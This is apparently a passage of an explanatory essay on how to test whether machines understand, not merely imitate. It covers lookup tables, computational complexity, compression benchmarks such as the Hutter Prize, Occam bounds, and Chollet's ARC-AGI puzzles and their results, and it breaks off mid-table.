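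A program could use an efficient primality test to check the following numbers one by one, but it might have to check too many. According to Cramér's conjecture, the gap between consecutive primes of n binary digits never exceeds about n^2, which is about 2 × 10^15 for the record prime of 2011. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, yields only a much weaker limit of about n × 2^(n/2), which for the same prime is a number with about 6.5 million digits.

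Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's models in November 2026, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. This doesn't make the next prime "known" in Aaronson's sense, because he had already considered in his earlier essay what would follow if the hypothesis were true. A proof of Cramér's conjecture would make the next prime known.

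Aaronson takes another example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 by rewriting the product as (40 + 3)(40 − 3), which is 1600 − 9. They will probably be slower to find the prime factors of 1591, although the answer contains the same information. If knowledge were a list of facts, it would be hard to say whether these people know the factors. Aaronson replies that each question belongs to an infinite family. People know a fast method for multiplying any two numbers, but none for factoring every number. Anyone can factor 1591 by trying the twelve primes up to 37, but this approach soon takes too long as the numbers get longer.

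On this account, knowing something often means having a method that answers a large, perhaps unlimited, family of questions in a reasonable time. Aaronson points out that we already use "know" this way when we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge. A finite table of products, like Levesque's table of sums, would not meet this standard because it gives no method for handling numbers longer than those it lists.

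The account also helps with the problem of logical omniscience. Standard formal theories treat people as knowing every logical consequence of what they know, so anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win. Aaronson instead describes knowledge in terms of methods rather than facts. In 1965, Alan Cobham listed axioms for the functions that a computer can work out efficiently. They start from simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and allow certain ways of combining them. A computer can evaluate any function built this way in polynomial time, however many times the axioms are applied. We can therefore suppose that a person has every method that follows from the ones she has, without supposing that she can compute everything.

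Aaronson raises several difficulties himself. One is that a question can belong to more than one family. Most people would find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in zero can answer at once. To answer quickly, a person needs a fast method for some family of questions and must also recognize that the question belongs to it. People can also have a method without realizing what it is for, so a complete theory would have to explain how they know about their own methods. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of omniscience, except in the limiting case where the questions grow without bound.

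### Whether a waterfall plays chess

Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave versions of an argument that computation depends on the observer. The laws of physics lead each possible starting state of a waterfall to a different final state. We can choose a large but finite number of these starting states, label each with a chess position, and label the final state it leads to with a good move in that position. Under these labels the waterfall plays chess, and under others it factors integers. Searle concludes that a computation has no meaning of its own, and so can't be what gives thoughts their meaning.

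Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. She would have to translate the position into a starting state, let the water fall, and translate the final state back into a move. To set up translations that give good moves, she would almost certainly have to work out those moves herself. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall computes nothing about chess for any observer, because the translation does all of that computation.

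Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they ask which of the problems solvable in polynomial time are the hardest. They call a problem hardest if all the others can be translated into it using much less computational power, such as a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the translation could use polynomial time, it could solve each problem without relying on the one it translates into, so every problem would qualify. Aaronson recommends the same rule for waterfalls. Someone who says that a waterfall and a chess program do equivalent computations should give a translation that isn't itself powerful enough to play chess.

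Searle could object that Aaronson assumes a reasonable way of describing the waterfall's states, and that what is reasonable depends on the observer. Aaronson replies that everyone who states a computational problem makes a similar assumption. Factoring would be trivial if each number came written as a product of its prime factors, but nobody would accept that as a method of factoring. His conjecture is unproved, though it is hard to imagine how the water could help. It answers the claim that anything can compute everything, but not the Chinese room argument, because a program that really does play chess might still mean nothing by its symbols.

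A lookup table for conversation needs no such translator, since the judge types and reads ordinary words. The work went into precomputing the table instead. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, say that using a huge table feels like cheating because it has "packed all of the actual computation in its code", leaving only routing.

### Finite people and unlimited sizes

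Growth rates describe what happens as questions get longer without limit, but every person's competence is finite. Under Cobham's axioms, any function that is zero except in finitely many cases counts as efficient, so a table for conversations of one fixed length counts as efficient however large it is. Similarly, Aaronson supposes that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes about 10^60 steps, which is impractical but still a fixed number. Theorists have proved that perfect play on an n by n board takes exponential time, but that doesn't strictly explain why someone who knows the rules can't play perfectly on an eight by eight board.

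Aaronson says it is unclear whether the Turing test even makes sense for conversations of unlimited length, because its standard is human conversation and people can converse only for so long. He therefore chose a finite figure, 10^20 bits, for his table. But to whatever extent longer tests do make sense, he wants to know whether the resources needed to pass them grow polynomially or exponentially. For chess, he argues from experience that growth rates seldom mislead in practice, and thinks we can trust them as explanations "until proven otherwise".

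If unlimited tests make no sense, then the speculation Aaronson offered Penrose also has no clear meaning for tests longer than a human could take part in. The argument against the lookup table still holds, because the table's size is enough to support it. Aaronson describes a program as efficient if about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses could plausibly simulate it, and a table with 10^(10^20) entries is obviously too large for that.

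A result from October 2026 shows how far growth rates and practice can diverge. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. Trying every choice of values for n variables takes 2^n attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method takes time exponential in n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis, and Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculated when OpenAI's method begins to save any work. The version that achieves the main theorem's bound tries every choice when there are fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. No computer could store a larger problem, so in practice the method is never better than trying everything. The hypothesis can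 no longer explain why 3-SAT is hard for real computers, but the problem is as hard for them as it was before.

### The state of P versus NP

In 2011 Aaronson saw little hope of proving that passing the Turing test takes exponential resources, because mathematicians couldn't even prove that P ≠ NP. P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, as with a completed Sudoku. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, *Transformation*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the question was still open.

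The prospects for a proof have changed, though. In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. One hard case is the permanent of a square table of numbers, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic proved that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. According to Quanta Magazine, it remains open whether this has any implications for P versus NP.

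In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point after the VP ≠ VNP result. That evening, OpenAI released a proof of the minimum growth rate for multiplying matrices. He had never expected that kind of result to be much easier than P ≠ NP. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt in his bones "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

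The theorist Lance Fortnow disagrees. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient method fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's parameters, and he sees no good way to do that. He also points out that the answer might change little in practice. If P = NP, the theoretically efficient method could still be too slow to use, and if P ≠ NP, existing programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

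A proof of P ≠ NP would do little to support Penrose. Problems that theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for computers, and nobody proposes factoring as a test that humans would pass and machines would fail. Aaronson suggests two other reasons people might be hard to simulate. Tasks like writing poetry might be hard for reasons unrelated to the usual mathematical problems. Or people might be unusually good at search problems with some larger pattern. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes if each hole holds only one, but the standard programs of 2011, given this problem as a list of logical conditions, would keep trying one arrangement after another. Aaronson's other examples of such searches were proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms. AI systems now prove major theorems and design new algorithms, so the second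 suggestion looks much weaker than it did.

A more basic obstacle, which better proof techniques wouldn't remove, is that "replies as a person would" has no exact definition, unlike P and NP. Until someone defines it, there is no theorem about the Turing test to prove.

### A passing program that nobody could find

When Aaronson revised his essay in August 2011, he added a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but would take exponential resources to find. On this view, a computer could simulate a human brain efficiently, but perhaps not with any program that people could ever write. Evolution did produce brains, so at least one process has succeeded. But as Aaronson says of evolution generally, nobody can calculate from first principles whether four billion years is a reasonable time for such a search.

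In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues tried to prove something similar about machine learning. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* argues that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. Van Rooij had cited Aaronson's essay as an inspiration in her 2018 talk *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their proof and disputes it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof runs roughly as follows.

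1. Suppose that an efficient learner exists. It receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them, and it finds a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than guessing would.
2. Give this learner a different set of examples, in which strings of bits are paired with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
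3. See whether the learner's program beats guessing. If it does, some short program gets every answer right.
4. Telling these two cases apart is intractable, by a 2022 result of Shuichi Hirahara's, so the efficient learner can't exist.

Guerzhoy says the error is in the change of examples. A learner that works on human behaviour won't necessarily work on arbitrary strings, because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, mostly make legal moves. If the learner has to handle any examples that a computer can efficiently generate, the proof works, but it then shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which theorists already knew.

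He also shows that the proof would rule out learning tasks that are known to be possible. Every step still holds if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks have learned to classify those photographs. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

This reply refutes the proof but not the conclusion, and Guerzhoy says that he hasn't shown that human-like AI is learnable. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, which is also missing from the speculation about the Turing test. It would also have to allow for learners whose design suits the task, as the design of the first networks to succeed on ImageNet suited natural images. Finding some human behaviour that no machine can learn wouldn't be enough. Nobody can learn to predict messages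 that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this has no bearing on whether a machine could learn to converse.

Kalai's possibility therefore remains a conjecture, but a narrower one. Developers found the parameters of GPT-4.5 and Llama by training, and both models can pass for human in a few minutes of typed conversation, so finding such programs is feasible. Finding one that could pass a much more demanding test might still be intractable.

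## Compression as a measure of understanding

Levesque's pamphlet for adding twenty numbers can replace a lookup table with 10^200 entries. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed making such compression a condition of intelligence, so that a machine would have to pass the Turing test and also hold a somewhat compressed representation of the subject under discussion. Their reason was that learning from examples goes together with finding shorter descriptions of them. The title of their 1998 version rightly calls the extension "non-behavioural", because a tester can't determine a program's length from its replies. Block would call this requirement psychologism, as he did Dennett's amendment.

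The requirement has to apply to the machine itself, because an enormous table can have a short description. The Aunt Bertha program and the procedure that unrolls it specify McDermott's table exactly, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) is little more than the length of the original program. By that measure the table and the program are about equally simple, and they differ only in how much space they take up.

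### Rebuilding what one hasn't memorized

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), goes further and argues that understanding consists in compression. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. She also has to know which information is relevant. Someone who can name the fonts in a logic textbook has information about logic, but not the kind that matters when a teacher is grading students.

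Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire proof that a system of logic was sound, so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and works out the rest. Wilkenfeld measures this compression by minimum description length, which is the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of whatever else is needed to specify the data. To store a long string of alternating 0s and 1s, for instance, a person needs only the rule and the first digit.

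Wilkenfeld admits that compression doesn't always improve understanding. If a proof contained a run of similar symbols, a rule for that run would shorten the proof without making it clearer. He answers that his account concerns people, who would rarely find such a rule useful. That is reasonable for people, but a tester can't simply apply the account to machines, which routinely exploit runs of symbols. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) later models what someone understands as a network of connections that can be compressed, so the structure of the knowledge counts as well as its size.

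### Turning predictions into bits

Researchers apply the idea to text using the fact that a program that predicts well can also compress well. Suppose a message uses only four letters and a predictor assigns them the probabilities below. A letter with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode.

| Letter | Probability | Cost in bits | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
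| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The message AABACABD takes 14 bits with this code. A predictor with no information about the letters would give each a probability of 1/4, and the message would take 16 bits. Bad predictions make the encoding longer, so a message of eight Ds takes 24 bits with this code instead of 16.

A letter with probability 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but no separate code can be that short. Arithmetic coding solves this by turning the whole message into one number. The coder divides the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so that A gets the first half, B the next quarter, and C and D an eighth each. If the first letter is B, the coder keeps the range from 1/2 to 3/4 and divides that in the same way. If the next letter is A, it keeps the first half of that range, from 1/2 to 5/8. This range is 1/8 wide, so three bits are enough to identify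 it, the same as two bits for B plus one for A. The decoder runs the same predictor, finds which part of the range contains the number, and recovers the letters one by one. Because the decoder needs the predictor, a fair measurement may need to include the predictor's length.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that in pretraining, developers adjust a language model to reduce the average number of bits needed to encode each word. Doubling the probability that the model gives the correct next word saves one bit on that word.

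The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed in 1999, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, that compression of a standard text could replace the Turing test. He argued that a machine wins the imitation game if its replies surprise the judge less than a person's do, which can happen when the judge has a poor idea of how people reply. Suppose that half of all people would answer an obscure question and half would say they had no idea, but the judge expects nine in ten to have no idea. A real person's reply then carries about 1.74 bits of surprise on average. A machine that always says it has no idea carries only 0.15 bits, so the judge would take it for the human. In a compression test, the machine has to predict what people actually wrote. If it gave zero probability to anyone answering the question, it could not encode an answer in any finite number of bits.

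### A billion characters of Wikipedia

The best-known competition of this kind is the Hutter Prize, which offers money for compressing enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program, so storing a sentence from the file in the program adds to the score. An ordinary benchmark has no such penalty for a model that has memorized the answers. The result can also convince outsiders in a way that a Turing test transcript can't, because anyone can run the program and check that it reproduces the file exactly.

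The Hutter Prize limits computing resources as well as length. A program may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, and must finish within a time that depends on the computer's speed, about 49 hours on one of the organizers' test machines. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024. The record still stood in the June 2026 listing and was only 5 per cent smaller than the best result from 2019. A more recent entry, *cmix-obias*, includes a small pre-trained neural network, whose parameters add 23,002 bytes to the score.

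Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file without these limits. The times in the table come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Program | Total size | Bits per character | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 MB | 2.58 | under 2 minutes |
| bzip2 | 254.0 MB | 2.03 | about 6 minutes |
| fx2-cmix (Hutter Prize record) | 110.8 MB | 0.89 | about 2 days |
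| cmix | 108.2 MB | 0.87 | about 7 days |
| nncp | 107.3 MB | 0.86 | about 3 days |
| tufazip | 105.4 MB | 0.84 | about 7 days |

The last program, described in *tufazip* (He, 2026), took second place on 7 September 2026. It needs two Nvidia B200 processors for about a week to compress the file, and about another week to restore it. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November a dozen hybrid programs could beat it, but that none of them relied on a neural network alone.

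Mahoney argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. Several programs have now compressed enwik9 to less than Shannon's one bit per character, but none of them would pass the test, so that figure can't serve as a pass mark. These results don't refute Mahoney, because his claim was about ideal compression and enwik9 is full of repetitive markup that makes it easier to predict than ordinary prose.

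Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the winning programs learn syntax, meaning or just formatting. He also suspects that recent entries fit enwik9 much more closely than they would other text. The rules allow this, even if a program fails on every other file. Since tuning adds to the program's length, it helps only when it exploits a real regularity in the file. But exploiting a regularity in the order of Wikipedia's articles is little evidence that a machine understands them.

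### Whether to count the model

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used large language models to compress data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained mainly on text, reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so a one-gigabyte file compressed with it would take up more than 140 times its original size if the model were included.

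Whether to count the model's size depends on the question. A model used to compress many files needs to be counted only once. If Chinchilla's savings over PNG held for other images, they would exceed the model's size after about 930 gigabytes of images. For speech, this would take about a terabyte. Leaving the model out is therefore fair to a general-purpose predictor, but it removes the protection against memorization, so the tester must make sure the text was not in the training data. Tacconelli (2026) made both kinds of measurement with a much smaller model, which reduced a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia to 11.74% of its size using about 500 megabytes of parameters. Because the model might have trained on Wikipedia, he also tested it on a document published after its training ended. It compressed that document to 0.723 bits per character, better than the 0.939 it achieved on Wikipedia.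 This is good evidence against memorization, although it comes from one document.

The program tufazip, by He, avoids the choice. The compressed file doesn't contain the network's 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole file. Instead, the network starts from a smaller one that takes up 4.33 megabytes, and keeps learning from the text as the program compresses it. The decoder starts from the same smaller network, restores the first stretch of text, learns from it, predicts the next stretch and so on, until it has repeated all the learning. The trained network is thus a long object with a short description, like McDermott's table. Producing the network from that description takes a week of computing, which the byte count doesn't measure.

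### Compression and other abilities

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 public language models on twelve benchmarks and measured how well they compressed recently collected text. The better compressors had higher average scores, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and score. This supports using compression as a quick way to compare language models with each other, but not with other programs, since fx2-cmix compresses Wikipedia extremely well and can't answer any benchmark questions. The correlation also doesn't establish whether better compression causes higher scores, since more parameters and more training text could improve both.

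*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, describes CompressARC, a system that solves puzzles by compressing them. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a set of tests in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, a network of about 76,000 parameters starts from random values and looks for a short description of that puzzle alone, which includes the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about twenty minutes on each with one consumer graphics card. It had never trained on any other puzzle, so contamination couldn't explain its success, though its designers had built in some knowledge of how such grids work, such as that colours are interchangeable.

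A year later, Case and Danger used no neural networks in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder sequel, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. It too relies on built-in knowledge, in the form of pattern-matchers that guide the search, and Case and Danger concede in a heading that "Compression Is Not All You Need". Both systems' scores are low, but nobody can attribute their correct answers to stored ones, and a theorem of learning theory gives a reason to expect that a short rule that fits the examples will also work on new cases.

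### What the shortest description leaves out

Compression tests aim at a file's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, but nobody can calculate that length. Finding a 105,388,353-byte program that prints enwik9 shows that the file's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that. Proving that it's no smaller would require showing that every shorter program fails to print the file. Many of those programs would still be running without having printed it, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Mahoney (2010) states this conclusion in a section heading, "Modeling is not computable", in *Data Compression Explained*.

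A compressor's failure to shorten data is weak evidence that the data has no short description. Gzip can shorten the first billion digits of pi only by removing the space wasted by storing each digit in a whole byte, yet a program of a few hundred bytes can print them all. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. That constant hardly matters for a billion bytes of Wikipedia, but it could be larger than a single exam answer.

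A more damaging objection is that ordinary compressors shrink text without understanding it. Gzip cuts Wikipedia to a third of its size by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. A defender can reply that understanding is a matter of degree, since gzip captures a little of the structure and better programs capture more. But following an argument may save very few bits. At tufazip's rate, a 100-word paragraph takes about 500 bits. If the paragraph sets out an argument and ends by answering yes or no, a program that can't follow the argument but knows that one of those words is coming loses only one bit, which it could easily recover with a better rule for punctuation. A tester could count only the bits spent on words that require reasoning, but choosing those words turns the compression test back into an examination.

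Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so Newman's impossibly slow chess program counts as a very short description of perfect play. If a short description were enough for understanding, anyone who knew the rules of chess and the idea of trying every move would understand the game completely. Wilkenfeld avoids this result by requiring that the compressed information be mentally useful, which rules out information that takes too long to unpack. Mahoney's benchmark does not avoid it, because its ranking depends only on size. Gzip restores Wikipedia in 17 seconds, while reaching a fact near the end of He's archive would take most of a week.

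### Putting a price on time

The simplest remedy is a fixed time limit. The length of the shortest program that prints a text within, say, a trillion steps is computable in principle, since a tester could run every shorter program for a trillion steps. The Hutter Prize is a practical version that sets the limit at about 49 hours and uses the shortest program anyone has found instead of the shortest possible. The limit excludes Newman's program, but it is arbitrary, since a program that takes 50 hours is hardly worse than one that takes 49.

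In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a measure that penalizes running time instead of limiting it. The measure is the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, so doubling the running time adds one bit. This weighting suits a search for programs, because each additional bit of length also doubles the number of programs to try. Levin's measure is computable, at least in principle, and it gives a lookup table a high score, almost all of which comes from the table's length.

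The measure penalizes a slow search much less heavily. If perfect chess takes 10^60 steps, as Aaronson supposed, the penalty for time is only about 200 bits, or 25 bytes. A chess program too slow to ever make its first move would still score far better than a practical one with a few megabytes of stored openings. Using the measure as a test of understanding therefore requires a steeper penalty for time, and there's no obvious way to choose one.

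Charles Bennett's logical depth, introduced in 1988, measures the time that the shortest or nearly shortest programs take to produce an object. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the string itself, and a program that contains the string can print it quickly. A list of the best moves in a thousand difficult chess positions would be deep if every short program that produces it had to run a long search. A deep list is therefore evidence that a lot of computation went into producing it, but not that whoever holds the list could repeat that computation.

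In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from a body of data. Among the predictors that run within the time limit, they take the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data when encoded using its predictions. The predictor's length is the data's epiplexity, a measure of its learnable structure. The length of the encoded data measures what still looks random to that observer. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because no predictor helps. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also has almost none, even though a short program produces it, because an observer without the seed can't find the pattern in time. By contrast, the generator's output has low Kolmogorov complexity, while the noise has high Kolmogorov complexity.

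The researchers also estimate epiplexity from the way a network learns, using the idea behind tufazip. Suppose a network uses 2 bits to encode each of the first 1,000 symbols and 1 bit for each symbol after that. The extra 1,000 bits used at the start are roughly the amount of structure it had to learn. This makes epiplexity more practical than the older measures, but it describes the data for a given observer and doesn't evaluate the observer. A tester could use it to choose material that contains something to learn, but would still need another way to find out whether a particular machine had learned it.

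### Two proofs of one theorem

A measure of correctness can be completely independent of length. For example, the first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines, and another, posted on 25 November 2026, has 76,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both through his own checks, which he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof checker accepts both versions in the same way, though one is more than 200 times longer than the other.

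The shorter proof looks like the better candidate for understanding by Wilkenfeld's standard, since it reaches the same theorem from much less text. But lines are a crude unit, because one line can call on a large library or have the computer search for a missing step, so some of the work is done during checking instead of being written out. We also can't tell from a proof's length what its author can do. Someone could memorize the 76,000 lines, as Wilkenfeld's fellow student memorized his proof, and someone who had written the 17 million lines might be able to restore any that went missing.

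## Generalization and learning efficiency as the measure

The length of a rule learned from examples helps predict how well it will handle new cases, although a proof's length is poor evidence of its author's ability. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's Razor* (1987) that a short rule that fits enough random examples is probably right about nearly all the others.

### Why a short rule carries over to new cases

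There are at most 2^b rules that are b bits long. Suppose one of them is wrong in more than a fraction r of all cases. The chance that it gets m random examples right is less than (1 − r)^m, which is at most e^(−rm). The chance that any of the bad rules survives is therefore less than 2^b × e^(−rm). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for r gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − d, a b-bit rule that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

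(b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m

Suppose a rule of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, fits 100,000 examples, and d is 0.001. Then b ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/d) is about 7. Their sum divided by 100,000 is 0.7%, so we can be 99.9% confident that the rule is wrong in at most 0.7% of cases.

A table that stores the examples gets no such guarantee. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, it needs at least one bit per example, or 100,000 bits, and the limit on its error rises to 69%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If it stores the questions too, at 200 bits per entry, the formula gives nearly 14,000%, which is no limit because error can't exceed 100%. The table might still do well on new cases, but its success on the old ones is no reason to expect that.

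Length matters here because the learner chooses the rule after seeing the examples, and with enough candidates one will fit by luck. If a system is already fixed when the tester draws the questions, there is only one candidate and the term b ln 2 drops out. A system of any size that answers 1,000 fresh random questions correctly has an error rate of at most 0.7%, with the same confidence as before. A tester who can't look inside the system can therefore use hidden questions instead of measuring its length.

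Both results assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A learner that sees only Levesque's lists of twenty numbers could settle on the rule "add the first twenty numbers and ignore the rest". This rule is short and fits every example, but it fails on nearly every list of twenty-one. Levesque credited his pamphlet's reader with knowing how to add because the method extends to longer lists, and the theorem can't establish that a learned rule will do so.

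### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet sets out to measure how well systems handle situations that neither they nor their developers had foreseen. He argues that skill at a task known in advance is no sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. His example is a table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With enough recorded play, the table could master any video game, but it would work only in situations nearly identical to those it had stored. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 play and beat top players, but it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

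Chollet attributes skill to a finished program and intelligence to the process that produced it. If an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to each query, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Block said much the same about his table's programmers, but he judged the table by how it produces each reply, whereas Chollet judges a system by how it acquired the ability to reply.

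He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In simplified form, his formula gives a learner this score on each task:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

He then averages over the ways the learning might go and over all the tasks. The last three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the part of that program the learner already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives in practice, added up step by step. Generalization difficulty is the part still missing given both the initial learner and the shortest program that handles the practice cases perfectly. If this practice program also handles the test, the difficulty and the score are both zero.

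Suppose the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 200 of those bits. The first learns the remaining 800 the first time it sees them. The second forgets some of what it learns and needs 1,600 bits of practice. If the difficulty is 0.5 for both, the ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 for the first learner and 0.5/(0.2 + 1.6) ≈ 0.28 for the second.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. The formula also ignores computing time, which Chollet mentions only as a possible addition. Newman's short but impossibly slow chess program would therefore count as a complete solution, and a learner who starts with the rules of chess would earn little credit for becoming a grandmaster.

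Chollet also doubts that the simplest rule generalizes best. He gives three labelled points on a line: −0.75 is false, 0.15 is true and −0.1 is true. A learner that has seen the first two might settle on "true if above zero", which mislabels the third. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Two examples are far too few for the guarantee of Blumer and colleagues to apply, so this doesn't contradict their result. It shows that a learner with little data depends on its assumptions, and Chollet built a test around that dependence.

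### From o3 to the 2026 puzzle results

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of grid puzzles like those CompressARC attempted, each with about three examples. Every cell of the answer must be right. With three examples and d at 0.001, Blumer's formula gives an error bound of more than 200% even for a rule of no length, so it can't explain anyone's success on a single puzzle. A solver must already expect certain kinds of rules. Chollet tried to limit these to rules based on ideas people seem to be born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. People designed most of the original 1,000 puzzles by hand, to make it hard for developers to generate unlimited practice material, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private.

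The human baseline depends on who takes the test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that these two were probably not typical and cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI puzzles within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with far more computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, called this a genuine breakthrough and not just brute force in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) highlighted the costs in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. On the 400 public puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% for $6,677, or about $17 each. It reached 91.5% with roughly 172 times the computing, or about $2,900 a puzzle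 if the price rose in proportion. Willison also quotes Chollet as saying that earlier models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, and that o3 had trained on the public training puzzles.

o3 could solve puzzles it hadn't seen, which earlier models mostly couldn't, but it was expensive to run. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* objects that the 2024 results generally went against the test's aims, because solvers relied on extra training with altered copies of the examples and on large numbers of candidate answers. The rules did allow practice on the training puzzles. Chollet had expected this practice not to help people, though he hadn't tested this.

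ARC-AGI-2, the harder sequel, followed in 2025. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. Commercial models did better by December, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, according to IntuitionLabs. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%.

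| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
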